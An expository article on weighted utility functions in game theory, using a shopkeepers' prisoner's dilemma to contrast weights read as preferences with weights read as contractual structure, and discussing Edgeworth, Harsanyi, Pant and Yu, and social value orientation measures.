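# Weights on other agents' payoffs: preferences or the structure of the game

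## The weighted utility function and two ways to read its weights

In game theory and economics, a weighted utility function describes an agent that judges an outcome by its own payoff plus some fraction, called the weight, of what other agents get. Economists use such functions to model altruistic people and firms with shareholders in common, and computer scientists use them as reward signals for learning programs. A weight of one half on a neighbour's income may mean that the agent is fond of the neighbour, or that it has a contract worth half of the neighbour's income and no feelings about the neighbour. The formula is the same in both cases, and in many situations the behaviour is too.

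### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game models a situation in which each agent's result depends on what the other agents do. *An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004) defines a strategic game by a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. The players can be people, firms or computer programs. A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game, which is just a single action when all players move once and at the same time.

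Suppose Ada and Bo each own a shop on the same street. Every month, each decides whether to help pay for advertising that brings customers to both shops. Helping is "cooperating", and not helping is "defecting". The table lists each shop's monthly profit in thousands of dollars, Ada's first.

| | Bo cooperates | Bo defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ada defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

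These numbers are material payoffs, meaning what an agent gets from an outcome in money or another stated unit, before any concern for others is counted. Assume Ada wants only profit. If Bo cooperates, she earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bo defects, she earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is her best reply to either choice, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same goes for Bo. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The only one here is for both to defect, although each would earn three times as much if both cooperated.

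Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition that payoffs must strictly decrease in this order: defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection, cooperating alone. In the shops' case, the payoffs are 5 > 3 > 1 > 0.

The argument assumed that Ada cares only about her profit. Utility is the number that represents how an agent ranks outcomes and gambles, taking all of its concerns into account. A purely self-interested agent's utility is the same as its material payoff. *Social preferences*, a chapter of CORE Econ's introductory textbook, describes an agent as having social preferences if its utility also depends on what happens to other people. Benefits to others raise an altruistic agent's utility and may lower the utility of a spiteful or envious one.

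### The formula

Write $\pi_i$ for the material payoff of agent $i$ and $U_i$ for its utility. The weighted utility function is

$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

Agent $i$'s utility gives weight 1 to its own payoff and weight $w_{ij}$ to the payoff of each other agent $j$. Ada's weight on Bo's payoff can differ from Bo's weight on hers.

The weight $w$ is the most of its own payoff that agent $i$ would give up to raise $j$'s payoff by one unit. At $w = 0$ the agent would give up nothing, and the formula reduces to $U_i = \pi_i$. At $w = 1$ the agent values a dollar for the other as much as a dollar of its own, so it maximises the sum of the two payoffs and is indifferent to how they divide. *Common Ownership*, from the economics blog Money and Banking, gives matching cases for firms: a firm whose only owner has no other holdings puts zero weight on a competitor's profit, while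 a firm that buys the competitor puts a weight of one on it.

With a negative weight, the agent is willing to give up some of its own payoff to make the other worse off. At $w = -1$ it maximises its lead, $\pi_i - \pi_j$, and if both agents do so their utilities sum to zero in every outcome. A spiteful person fits that description, and so does a salesman whose bonus depends on beating a colleague. Weights above 1 are also mathematically possible, though most of the literature uses weights between 0 and 1.

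The formula makes the strong assumption that an agent will trade its own payoff for another's at the same rate however much each already has. CORE Econ's example of an altruist violates this assumption. Zoë, a student, wins £200 and can share it with her flatmate Yvonne. If each had £120, Zoë would give up only £4 to get Yvonne another £10, a weight of 0.4. With the actual £200, she keeps £140 and gives Yvonne £60. No constant weight produces that choice when each pound she gives up becomes a pound for Yvonne. If the weight were below 1 she would keep everything, above 1 she would give everything away, and at 1 she would be indifferent between all splits. The weighted sum is best taken as an approximation for agents whose concern for others does not change much over the range of outcomes in the game.

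### The prisoner's dilemma at different weights

Now let Ada and Bo put the same weight $w$ on each other's profit. Replacing each agent's material payoffs with its weighted utilities gives the transformed game, which can have different equilibria from the original.

When Bo defects and Ada cooperates, she gets 0 and Bo gets 5, so her utility is $5w$. If she defects too, each of them gets 1, so her utility is $1 + w$. Cooperating is therefore a best reply to defection when $5w \geq 1 + w$, which means $w \geq 1/4$.

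When Bo cooperates, Ada's utility is $3 + 3w$ if she cooperates and 5 if she defects, since Bo earns nothing when she defects. Cooperation is therefore a best reply when $3 + 3w \geq 5$, or $w \geq 2/3$.

The two thresholds are ratios of cost to benefit. Cooperating with a defector costs Ada 1 and raises Bo's profit by 4. Cooperating with a cooperator costs her 2 and raises Bo's profit by only 3, so she needs a much larger weight before she will do it. Below 1/4 the game remains a prisoner's dilemma with one equilibrium, joint defection. The first table is the case $w = 0$. At $w = 1/2$, between the thresholds, the utilities are these:

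| $w = 1/2$ | Bo cooperates | Bo defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Ada defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is the game of Chicken, which biologists call hawk–dove. The name comes from a story of two drivers racing towards each other. Each would rather drive straight on while the other swerves, but a crash is worse for both than swerving. Ada's best reply is now to do the opposite of what Bo does. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies (strategies that involve no randomising), and in each, one owner pays for the advertising while the other benefits without paying. In a third equilibrium, each owner randomises, cooperating with probability 2/3. Joint cooperation is still not an equilibrium, even though each owner counts the other's profit at half the value of their own.

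At $w = 2/3$ the temptation to defect against a cooperator has just disappeared:

| $w = 2/3$ | Bo cooperates | Bo defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 5, 5 | 3⅓, 5 |
| **Ada defects** | 5, 3⅓ | 1⅔, 1⅔ |

At $w = 2/3$, Ada does better by cooperating if Bo defects and equally well either way if Bo cooperates. Joint cooperation is now an equilibrium, but because of the tie, so is any other pair of strategies in which at least one player cooperates for certain. The game is on the border between Chicken and a harmony game. When $w$ is above 2/3, the tie disappears, cooperation is dominant, and joint cooperation is the only equilibrium.

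### Two readings of the same weight

These calculations did not depend on why the weights were 1/2 or 2/3. Suppose both weights are 1/2, but for different reasons. Ada is fond of Bo and values each dollar of his shop's profit as much as fifty cents of her own, though nobody pays her to. Bo is indifferent to Ada, but the wholesaler who supplies both shops pays him a bonus equal to half of her shop's profit, which leaves her profit unchanged. Ada and Bo each maximise their own shop's profit plus half of the other's, so the matrix for $w = 1/2$ describes them both.

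On the preference reading, which is correct for Ada, a weight measures how much the agent cares about the other's payoff. The structural reading is correct for Bo. On that reading, a weight represents how the situation ties the agent's own results to the other's payoff.

The difference lies in what the utility numbers consist of. In the equilibrium where Ada pays for the advertising alone, her utility is 2.5, but her shop earns nothing. In the equilibrium where Bo pays alone, his utility is also 2.5, and he takes home 2,500 dollars. If Bo's bonus were counted as ordinary income and his weight set to zero, none of his payoffs in the matrix would change. Ada has no such income, so her 2.5 reflects only her preferences.

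A single weight can also come from both sources. If the wholesaler offered Ada a quarter of Bo's profit, and she was still fond of him, her total weight would be 3/4. That is above the upper threshold, so she would cooperate whatever Bo did. An observer who knew only the total could not tell how much of it came from affection.

### Why the payoffs need a common unit

The size of a weight depends on the units in which the payoffs are measured. Suppose that Ada's profits stay in thousands of dollars but Bo's are now recorded in units of five hundred. The numbers for his possible profits double to 10, 6, 2 and 0, so Ada's weight must halve from 1/2 to 1/4 to keep her utilities the same, even though her attitude has not changed. The statement "Ada's weight is 1/2" is therefore meaningful only if we know the units of both payoffs. Changing both units by the same factor leaves the weight unchanged,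 and adding a constant to Bo's payoffs does not affect Ada's choices.

The size of the gaps between payoffs matters too, and a bare ranking does not supply it. CORE Econ has a prisoner's dilemma between two farmers, Anil and Bala, who choose between a toxic pesticide and a harmless method of pest control. The payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order as the shops' 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the farmers' game, however, cooperation always costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other 2, so under the weighted formula both thresholds fall at 1/2. The farmers go straight from a prisoner's dilemma to dominant cooperation, and the range in which the shopkeepers play Chicken does not exist for them. (CORE Econ's own Anil has curved preferences like Zoë's, and for him too cooperation becomes dominant.)

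A common unit is easy to find when both payoffs are money. It is harder to find when one agent's payoff is profit and the other's is health, or when the payoffs are themselves utilities, since the scale of a utility function is set by convention. Anyone who puts a weight on another agent's happiness must first define a unit of happiness.

### From sympathy to structure

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, the economist who gave the weight its first well-known name, accepted that burden openly. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), an attempt to put economics and utilitarian ethics into mathematical form, he took it as an axiom that pleasure is measurable and that different beings' pleasures can be measured on a common scale. He proposed the just-perceivable increment of pleasure as the unit.

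The formula appears in a footnote. Edgeworth was studying two contractors, X and Y, who bargain over terms. He used the term "contract curve" for the line of settlements at which neither can gain without a loss to the other. If the contractors feel some sympathy for each other, he wrote, then X, whose own utility is $P$, will in a calm moment maximise $P + \lambda\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is Y's utility and $\lambda$ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Y has a coefficient of its own. He found that sympathy leaves the contract curve in place but shortens it from both ends, and that as the coefficients grow it narrows to the single point with the greatest total utility. Elsewhere in the book he placed most real people between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian, because for them the happiness of others "counts for a fraction".

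That is the preference reading without qualification. Later work kept the word "sympathy" for weights that come from shared ownership and don't require firms to feel anything for their rivals. Azar and Vives (2021), in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, derive the weight a firm puts on other firms' profits from the holdings of investors who own parts of several firms, and they note that Edgeworth called this term effective sympathy. *Free entry* (2024) reports an average "Edgeworth sympathy coefficient" for 1,500 large firms, calculated from data on institutional shareholdings.

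Vik Pant and Eric Yu of the University of Toronto state the structural reading explicitly. They study "coopetition", in which the same parties cooperate to create value and compete over its division. Their weight is an interdependence coefficient $D$, between 0 and 1, for how far one actor's goals depend on another. Their *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) describes an actor's concern for a partner's success as rational self-interest rather than altruism. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), the manual for a set of test environments for learning agents, goes further and states that the formula is "not an assumption about agent preferences" in the game theorist John Harsanyi's sense. According to Pant and Yu, the coefficient encodes the institutional or relational structure around the agents. Two agents with nearly independent operations get a low $D$ even if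 they are benevolent toward each other, so Ada's affection for Bo would not raise her $D$.

Pant and Yu's wording is not always consistent with this. The same manual defines $D$ as the weight that an agent places on another's payoff in its own utility, and explains a coefficient of 1 as meaning that the agent values the other's payoff as much as its own. The 2025 report, just after denying altruism, describes the result as a kind of other-regarding preference derived from dependence. Whether the denial is correct depends on what a utility function should contain, and Pant and Yu name Harsanyi as the authority they depart from on that question.

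## What a utility function contains in Harsanyi's theory of games

John Harsanyi wrote about utility as both a game theorist and a moral philosopher. Pant and Yu cite his three-part article of 1967–68 on games whose players lack information about each other. The article separates what happens in a game from how much each player values it, and the two readings of a weight, as a preference or as part of the game's structure, differ on that point. The article is not about concern for other people, and Harsanyi's views on altruism are in his writings on ethics.

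### From strategies to payoffs

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, divides the path from a choice to a payoff into two steps. The players' strategies $s_1, \dots, s_n$ lead to a physical outcome $y$, and the rule that connects them is the outcome function $Y$. Each player $i$ then derives some utility from that outcome, according to a utility function $X_i$. Putting one function inside the other gives the player's payoff function:

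$$U_i(s_1, \dots, s_n) = X_i\big(Y(s_1, \dots, s_n)\big)$$

"Payoff" in this vocabulary means utility. Material payoffs, such as the profits of Ada's and Bo's shops, are part of the outcome. When Ada cooperates and Bo defects, the outcome is that her shop earns nothing and his earns 5. Ada's utility function assigns 0 to that outcome if she is selfish and 2.5 if she puts a weight of 1/2 on Bo's profit.

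Harsanyi wanted a way to deal with players' ignorance. Suppose Bo does not know Ada's payoffs. His choice depends on what he believes about them, on what he thinks she believes about his payoffs, on what he thinks she thinks he believes about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi represented everything the players might not know as uncertainty about payoff functions, and assigned probabilities to those functions.

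A player may not know the outcome function $Y$. Bo, for example, may not know how many customers the advertising will bring. He also may not know a utility function $X_i$, perhaps because he is unsure whether Ada likes him. In both cases he doesn't know a payoff function, since $U_i$ combines $X_i$ and $Y$. Bo may also not know which strategies Ada has, because she may lack the cash to pay for any advertising. He can treat this too as not knowing a payoff function, by keeping "cooperate" on her list of strategies but giving it a payoff so low that she would never choose it if she lacked the cash.

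Harsanyi uses a military example to show that how we classify ignorance depends partly on how we describe the situation. An army does not know how many guns of a certain quality the enemy has. If an enemy strategy is "fire half of the guns", the army cannot predict its outcome. If the strategy is "fire two hundred guns", the army does not know whether that strategy is available to the enemy.

After expressing all the unknowns as unknowns about payoff functions, Harsanyi replaces the original game with one that begins with a lottery. The lottery gives each player a "type", which specifies the player's payoff function and beliefs about the other players. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the lottery's odds. The replacement works if the players' beliefs are consistent with a single set of odds. Game theorists now call the resulting game a Bayesian game.

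Suppose Bo puts a weight of 1/2 on Ada's profit and thinks her weight on his is either 0 or 3/4. Whatever he does, she defects if her weight is 0 and cooperates if it is 3/4. Let $q$ be the probability he assigns to 3/4. Cooperating gives Bo an expected utility of $4.5q + 2.5(1-q)$ and defecting gives $5q + 1.5(1-q)$, so he cooperates when $q$ is below 2/3.

Bo doesn't need to know here whether Ada's weight of 3/4 comes from affection or a bonus. Harsanyi notes that some parameters of a payoff function belong to the player's "subjective utility function" and others to the environment, such as the player's resources. A type combines both kinds, but this does no harm when predicting play in a given game.

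### One matrix from two sources

Now suppose Ada and Bo care only about money and sign a contract under which each keeps 60% of their own shop's profit and gives 40% to the other owner. If Ada pays for the advertising alone, her shop still earns nothing, but she receives 40% of Bo's 5, which is 2, and he keeps 3. The table shows the money each owner takes home.

| 60/40 contract | Bo cooperates | Bo defects |
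|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Ada defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Write $\pi_1$ for the profit of Ada's shop and $\pi_2$ for that of Bo's. Ada's utility is her take-home money:

$$0.6\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2 = 0.6\left(\pi_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\pi_2\right)$$

The 0.6 in front of the bracket affects only the scale of her utility, and that scale is arbitrary. She therefore ranks all outcomes and gambles exactly as a player with no contract and a sympathy weight of 2/3 does. Multiplying every number in the table by 5/3 gives the earlier matrix for $w = 2/3$.

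In Harsanyi's terms, the contract changes $Y$. "Ada cooperates, Bo defects" leads to incomes of 0 and 5 without the contract, and 2 and 3 with it. Ada's $X_1$ remains the same selfish function. Sympathy changes $X_1$ and leaves $Y$ as it was. The incomes stay at 0 and 5, but Ada values that outcome at 3⅓. The contract and sympathy produce the same payoff function, apart from scale, so nobody can tell from $U_1$ which of them produced it.

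The algebra assumes that Ada's utility rises in proportion to her money. Harsanyi points out in a footnote that players may know that another player prefers more money to less without knowing how much risk that player would take to get it. Attitudes to risk can matter when players randomise. If a contract requires each owner to give the other a third of their shop's profit, the weight is 1/2 and the shops play Chicken. In the equilibrium where both owners randomise, the probability of cooperating rises from 2/3 to about 0.76 if their utility is the square root of their take-home money. The probability would change in the same way for sympathetic players with the same attitude to risk, so the change does not show where the weight comes from.

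In the same footnote, Harsanyi also writes that when the outcome is just a sum of money for each player, we can usually assume that a player's utility increases with that player's own money. This assumption about selfishness is not part of his definition of utility, but where it holds, any weight on a rival's profit has to come from the outcome function.

A weight can also have both sources, and then we have to apply the outcome function before the utility function. Suppose Ada keeps the 60/40 contract and also values each dollar that Bo takes home at fifty cents. Her utility is

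$$(0.6\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4\pi_1 + 0.6\pi_2) = 0.8\pi_1 + 0.7\pi_2$$

which is a weight of 7/8. Simply adding 2/3 and 1/2 would give 7/6. That sum is too high because 40% of what Ada's own shop earns now goes to someone she likes, so her affection also makes her own shop's profit worth more to her. The wholesaler's bonus in the earlier example did add up neatly with affection, but only because it left the other shop's profit unchanged.

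### Personal and moral preferences

Harsanyi allowed players to be unselfish. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), an essay that defends a form of utilitarianism, he describes game theory as the study of individuals who each pursue their own objectives, which may be "selfish or unselfish", depending on the individual's utility function. He notes that altruists can get into a strategic conflict as easily as egoists if their altruistic goals differ. For example, Ada and Bo play Chicken at $w = 1/2$ although each wishes the other well.

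In *Rational Behaviour and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*, Harsanyi (1977) treats game theory and ethics as separate branches of one general theory of rational behaviour. Game theory is about individuals who each pursue their own interests, and ethics is about the common interests of society. A person takes part in both, so Harsanyi gives each person two sets of preferences.

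The utility function $U_i$ represents personal preferences, which guide everyday behaviour. According to Harsanyi, most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish, but they give more weight to the interests of themselves, their family and their friends than to those of strangers. Ada's fondness for Bo is one such preference. Her personal preferences could also include a large weight for her children, a smaller one for her colleagues and one close to zero for people she has never met.

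Moral preferences are the ones a person has when taking an impartial view, which for some people may be very rare. By definition they give everyone's interests the same weight, and they may or may not affect what the person does. Harsanyi's example is a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it. That is a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, the millionaire has to choose as if he had an equal chance of ending up in every position in society. A rational person in that situation, Harsanyi argues, would choose the system with the highest average utility:

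$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j$$

The distinction goes back to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where Harsanyi calls the two sets "subjective" and "ethical" preferences. In a note, he writes that someone may morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him and still prefer it or even fight for it. Harsanyi thought this regrettable but not illogical.

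In the same note, Harsanyi classes even what the economist Kenneth Arrow called "values" as subjective preferences. Arrow had distinguished a person's tastes, which concern only their own consumption, from their values, which also include ethical considerations and the effects of other people's consumption. If Ada pays her share because she thinks free riding is unfair, her utility function includes her sense of fairness as well as her interest in money.

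In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi rejects the view that sympathetic people help others only for the good feeling it gives them, which would make every preference weight a kind of income. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and their own pleasure in it is secondary. More generally, he argues, people want certain things to be true of the world and would not settle for the illusion that they are. On this account, an affectionate Ada wants Bo's shop to prosper, and we need not assume a hidden benefit to her to explain why.

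### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's work does contain an explicit weighted sum over people, in a theorem about moral judgments. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, trace the theorem to the 1955 article and to chapter 4 of the 1977 book. It uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which measure how strongly people want something by the gambles they would accept. In an example from the essay, a man pays 5 dollars for one chance in a thousand of winning 1,000 dollars. The prize is only 200 times the price, but his utility for winning must be at least a thousand times his disutility for losing the 5 dollars.

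As Harsanyi states it in the essay, the theorem has three premises:

- The personal preferences of every individual satisfy the axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.
- The moral preferences of the person who makes the judgment, whom later writers call the observer, satisfy them too.
- If at least one individual prefers A to B, and nobody prefers B to A, then the observer morally prefers A.

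From these it follows that the observer's moral ranking takes the form

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j U_j, \qquad a_j > 0$$

If we also assume that the observer treats all individuals alike, the weights $a_j$ are equal. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the premise linking the observer to the individuals as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes moral evaluation depend only on how individuals evaluate things.

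d'Aspremont and Mongin give a version with a weaker link: when every individual is indifferent between two options, the observer is indifferent as well. This is enough for a weighted sum plus a constant, though not for positive weights. The reason is fairly simple. If the observer is indifferent whenever all the individuals are, then $W$ can depend only on the list of their utilities. Now toss a coin between two prospects. Each individual's utility for the coin toss is the average of that person's utilities for the two prospects, and the observer's $W$ is likewise the average of its two values. The same holds for any other odds. A function that turns averages into averages in this way has to be linear, up to a constant.

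The weights $a_j$ differ from sympathy weights, although the formula is similar. $W$ ranks outcomes from the standpoint of society, and a person can hold such a ranking without acting on it, whereas a player's utility function must represent the preferences the player acts on. The theorem also starts from complete utilities, so Ada's $U_1$ already includes her fondness for Bo before the observer weights it. If the observer is Ada herself, her own utility counts no more than anyone else's.

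Nor does a player have to satisfy the premises. Take two outcomes in which Ada's shop earns 3 and Bo's earns either 3 or 2, and suppose that both owners are selfish. Ada, as a player, is indifferent between these outcomes. As a moral observer she must prefer the one in which Bo earns 3, since he prefers it and nobody objects. (The economists Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel later used the theorem's mathematics for a player's own preferences, but they needed different premises to do it.)

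Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and ill will from social utility, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. But a spiteful player's own utility function still includes the negative weight he puts on others' payoffs, because leaving it out would give wrong predictions of how he plays.

Units are also a bigger problem for the observer, who has to put different people's utilities on a common scale that gambles alone do not provide. Harsanyi's solution is to use empathy. We imagine having another person's tastes, upbringing and circumstances, and ask how much satisfaction we would then get. This assumes that people react alike once we have allowed for such differences. He admits that nobody can test this assumption directly, but says that we also rely on it when we take other people to be conscious.

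Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the result as an argument for utilitarianism. One common complaint is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent choices among gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Harsanyi thought they reflected how much people care about things, not just their attitudes to gambling, since someone who takes large risks for something, such as risking his life to get a university education, must care about it a great deal. This dispute is about what the sum means for ethics and gives no reason to treat the $a_j$ as weights that a player uses.

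### Payoffs that already include every concern

Harsanyi writes that in most branches of economics, a person's utility function represents all of the person's preferences. Many game theorists conclude from this that a matrix of utilities already accounts for every reason a player might have for choosing one strategy over another. If someone objects that Ada might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma out of loyalty, the standard reply is that a loyal Ada has different payoffs, so she is not in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the profits have the structure of one.

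The economist Ken Binmore defends a stricter version, in which the analyst derives the payoffs from the player's choices. The analyst first asks what Ada would do if she knew that Bo had cooperated. If she would cooperate too, the analyst gives joint cooperation a higher number in her matrix than defecting alone, whatever her motive. The analyst then asks what she would do if she knew that Bo had defected. Only someone who would defect in both cases has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. It is then almost a tautology that such a person also defects without knowing Bo's choice.

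In the second paper of a series that began from John Rawls's theory of the social contract, Binmore rejects Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism but keeps his framework for utility. The two disagree, however, about what a utility function is for. Harsanyi thought that preferences explain choices, and that choices are sometimes poor evidence of preferences. One of his examples is a patient with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug because he wrongly believes it is the best one. The patient would prefer a different drug if he knew the facts.

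For Harsanyi, one can ask whether Ada puts weight on Bo's profit for his sake or because of a contract, since these are different explanations of the same choice. On the strict revealed-preference view, if Ada would make the same choices in a game either way, her payoffs in it are the same, and any difference between the two cases has to lie outside the payoff matrix.

Complete payoffs are also hard to use in practice, because nobody can observe them directly. An analyst who waits for the choices before assigning the payoffs cannot use those payoffs to predict the same choices. Economists usually have data on profits or on earnings in an experiment. The weighted formula is a hypothesis about how to get from these material payoffs to utilities, so the weight has no further use once the utilities are complete.

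Suppose an analyst overlooks this and starts from the matrix for $w = 1/2$, whose entries are already utilities. Knowing that Ada is fond of Bo, the analyst adds half of his utility to hers:

$$U_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}U_2 = \left(\pi_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\pi_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_1\right) = 1.25\left(\pi_1 + 0.8\pi_2\right)$$

The mistake raises Ada's weight from 1/2 to 4/5, past the threshold of 2/3, so the analyst predicts that she will cooperate whatever Bo does. With her actual weight of 1/2, she is playing Chicken. If Bo were selfish, so that $U_2 = \pi_2$, the mistake would double her weight, from 1/2 to 1.

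One can make the same mistake with a structural weight. The take-home table for the 60/40 contract already includes the 40% share, so adding a further weight to those figures because Ada depends on Bo's profits counts the contract twice. The payoffs in the formula must be material payoffs, calculated before including the concern or tie that the weight represents.

Some models let one agent care about the other's whole utility, including the other's sympathies. If $U_1 = \pi_1 + kU_2$ and $U_2 = \pi_2 + kU_1$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, each utility depends on the other, so we have to solve the two equations together. This gives $U_1 = (\pi_1 + k\pi_2)/(1 - k^2)$. Apart from scale, agent 1 again puts a weight of $k$ on agent 2's material payoff.

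### Pant and Yu's appeal to Harsanyi

Pant and Yu cite the 1967–68 papers to support their statement that the weighted formula is not an assumption about preferences in Harsanyi's sense. If by "preferences" they mean feelings of goodwill, the citation does not fit. In those papers, a utility function specifies the utility a player derives from each physical outcome, whatever the player's motives. The later parts are about equilibrium and the probability distribution over types. Harsanyi's essays on ethics do discuss altruism, but they would not help Pant and Yu much either, because he puts selfish and unselfish aims into the same utility function. A firm with purely selfish reasons for wanting its partner to succeed still has a preference in his sense.

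But his framework allows structural weights. In one example from the 1967 paper, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources exactly. Harsanyi lets a firm's costs and resources, which are not preferences, determine its payoff function. A shareholding in the rival firm could enter in the same way. So Pant and Yu could mean that their weight belongs to the outcome function $Y$ rather than the utility function $X_i$. That claim would be clear, and they could state it in terms taken from the papers they cite, but those papers would not show that it is true.

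The weight in the 60/40 contract is structural, since the 40% ends up in Ada's bank account. For Pant and Yu's coefficient $D_{ij}$, the answer depends on what the material payoff $\pi_i$ leaves out. If $\pi_i$ covers everything that actor $i$ gets, the extra term $D_{ij}\pi_j$ can only represent how the actor values the partner's result, so the weight is a preference. If $\pi_i$ leaves out some later gain that depends on the partner's success, such as next year's orders from a customer who stays in business, the extra term may stand for that gain, which would make the weight structural.

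The design of Pant and Yu's software, Coopetition-Gym, fits the preference reading better than their statement does. It keeps payoffs separate from rewards, which are the numbers a learning program is trained to maximise. Users can switch from a "private" reward to an "integrated" one, which includes the coefficients, without changing the payoffs. In Harsanyi's terms, the switch replaces $X_i$ and leaves $Y$ unchanged, whereas a contract or a shareholding would change $Y$.

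Pant and Yu have a possible reply, because the line between $Y$ and $X_i$ depends on how we describe the outcome, as it did with the army's guns. If the outcome is only what the two shops earn before any money changes hands, then even the 60/40 contract appears in $X_1$, because Ada gets some of what Bo's shop earns and so prefers that it earn more. If the outcome includes what each owner finally takes home, the contract is part of $Y$ instead. Pant and Yu could likewise describe their outcomes more fully and count an actor's dependence on its partner as gains and losses of the actor's own. They would then have to show that these gains and losses equal $D_{ij}$ times the partner's payoff.

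## Weights as an agent's own preferences

If Ada's weight on Bo's profit comes from her fondness for him, it should also affect her other choices involving him, so a researcher should be able to measure it outside the prisoner's dilemma. In tests that psychologists and economists have devised for this purpose, many people give up money for a stranger, and they do it consistently enough for a utility function to describe their choices. The single constant weight in the basic formula describes those choices less well, because how much people value another person's payoff depends on which of them has more and on how the other person has behaved.

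### Measuring a weight

A player's choice in a game depends on beliefs as well as weights. If Ada defects, an observer can't tell whether she cares little about Bo or expects him to pay for the advertising. To remove the effect of beliefs, researchers have a participant choose between pairs of payments, each with one payment for herself and one for a stranger who has no say. Psychologists call the pattern in her choices her social value orientation.

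The usual score is an angle. Draw a graph with the participant's own payment $\pi_s$ on the horizontal axis and the stranger's payment $\pi_o$ on the vertical axis, and suppose that the available pairs form a circle. Someone who maximises $\pi_s + w\pi_o$ picks the point on the circle that lies furthest in the direction $(1, w)$. A line from the centre to that point makes an angle $\theta$ with the horizontal, and

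$$\tan\theta = w$$

A selfish person has an angle of 0°. A weight of 1/2 gives an angle of about 27°, and a weight of 1 gives 45°. Someone who wants only to be ahead has an angle of −45°.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, replaced the circle with six straight lines. On one line, the participant keeps between 50 and 100 units and the stranger gets the rest of 150. On another, she can give up as much as 15 units to raise the stranger's payment by as much as 35. If $\bar A_s$ and $\bar A_o$ are the average payments she chooses for herself and the stranger, her angle is

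$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\bar A_o - 50}{\bar A_s - 50}$$

Murphy and colleagues call people with angles above about 57° altruists, those from about 22° to 57° prosocial, those from −12° to 22° individualists, and those below −12° competitive.

On this test, however, the tangent of the angle no longer equals the weight. Someone with a constant weight chooses one end of each line, except where a tie makes her indifferent, so only a few angles are possible. Every weight between 0 and 7/17 (about 0.41) leads to the same choices on the six lines and an angle of 7.82°. Every weight between 3/7 and 1 leads to 37.09°. Ada's weight of 1/2 therefore gives an angle of 37.09°, whose tangent is 0.76. The most common angle in the sample was 7.82°, which Murphy and colleagues describe as perfectly individualistic, though a person with a weight of 0.4 would get it too. Other participants had angles that no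 constant weight produces, so they either made mistakes or had more complicated preferences.

The scores are stable in the short run. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, their two angles had a correlation of 0.915. Almost all participants (98%) made choices that fit a consistent ranking of the options. In a separate group of 100 people who took the test and then played a single prisoner's dilemma for money, those with larger angles cooperated more often, but the correlation was only 0.239. The test doesn't measure what the players expected of each other, which may partly explain why the correlation was not higher.

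A low score doesn't prove that someone cares little about others, either, because a measured weight depends on whom the participant has in mind. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of economic models of unselfish behaviour, notes that a participant could keep all the money during an experiment and later give it to people who need it more than a fellow participant does. He also asks why participants should care about one another's earnings but not about those of the experimenter, who pays for everything.

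### Whether giving fits a utility function

Before estimating a weight, one might ask whether people who give money away are maximising anything. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) tested this with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner under eight or eleven budgets, which differed in the number of tokens and in how many points a token was worth to each person. A student might have 60 tokens worth 2 points each to her and 1 to her partner, and in another round 60 tokens with those values reversed.

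GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, tests whether a person's choices contradict each other. She reveals a preference for A over B if she chooses A when she could have had B, and a chain of such choices can reveal a preference indirectly. GARP requires that if her choices reveal a preference for A over B, she never picks B when she could have had A with budget left over. With budgets like these, a person's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

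Suppose a student passes on 50 of the 60 tokens when each is worth two points to her and one to her partner, so that she gets 20 points and her partner gets 50. When the values are reversed, she passes on only 10, so she gets 50 points and her partner gets 20. In each round she could have produced the other round's payoffs and had tokens left over. No utility function that increases with both payoffs can explain her choices.

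Such contradictions were rare. Only 18 students violated any of the consistency conditions that Andreoni and Miller checked, and small changes in their choices would have removed the violations for all but three of them. The test was hard to pass by chance. Among simulated people who chose at random, 78% failed with eight budgets and 95% failed with eleven.

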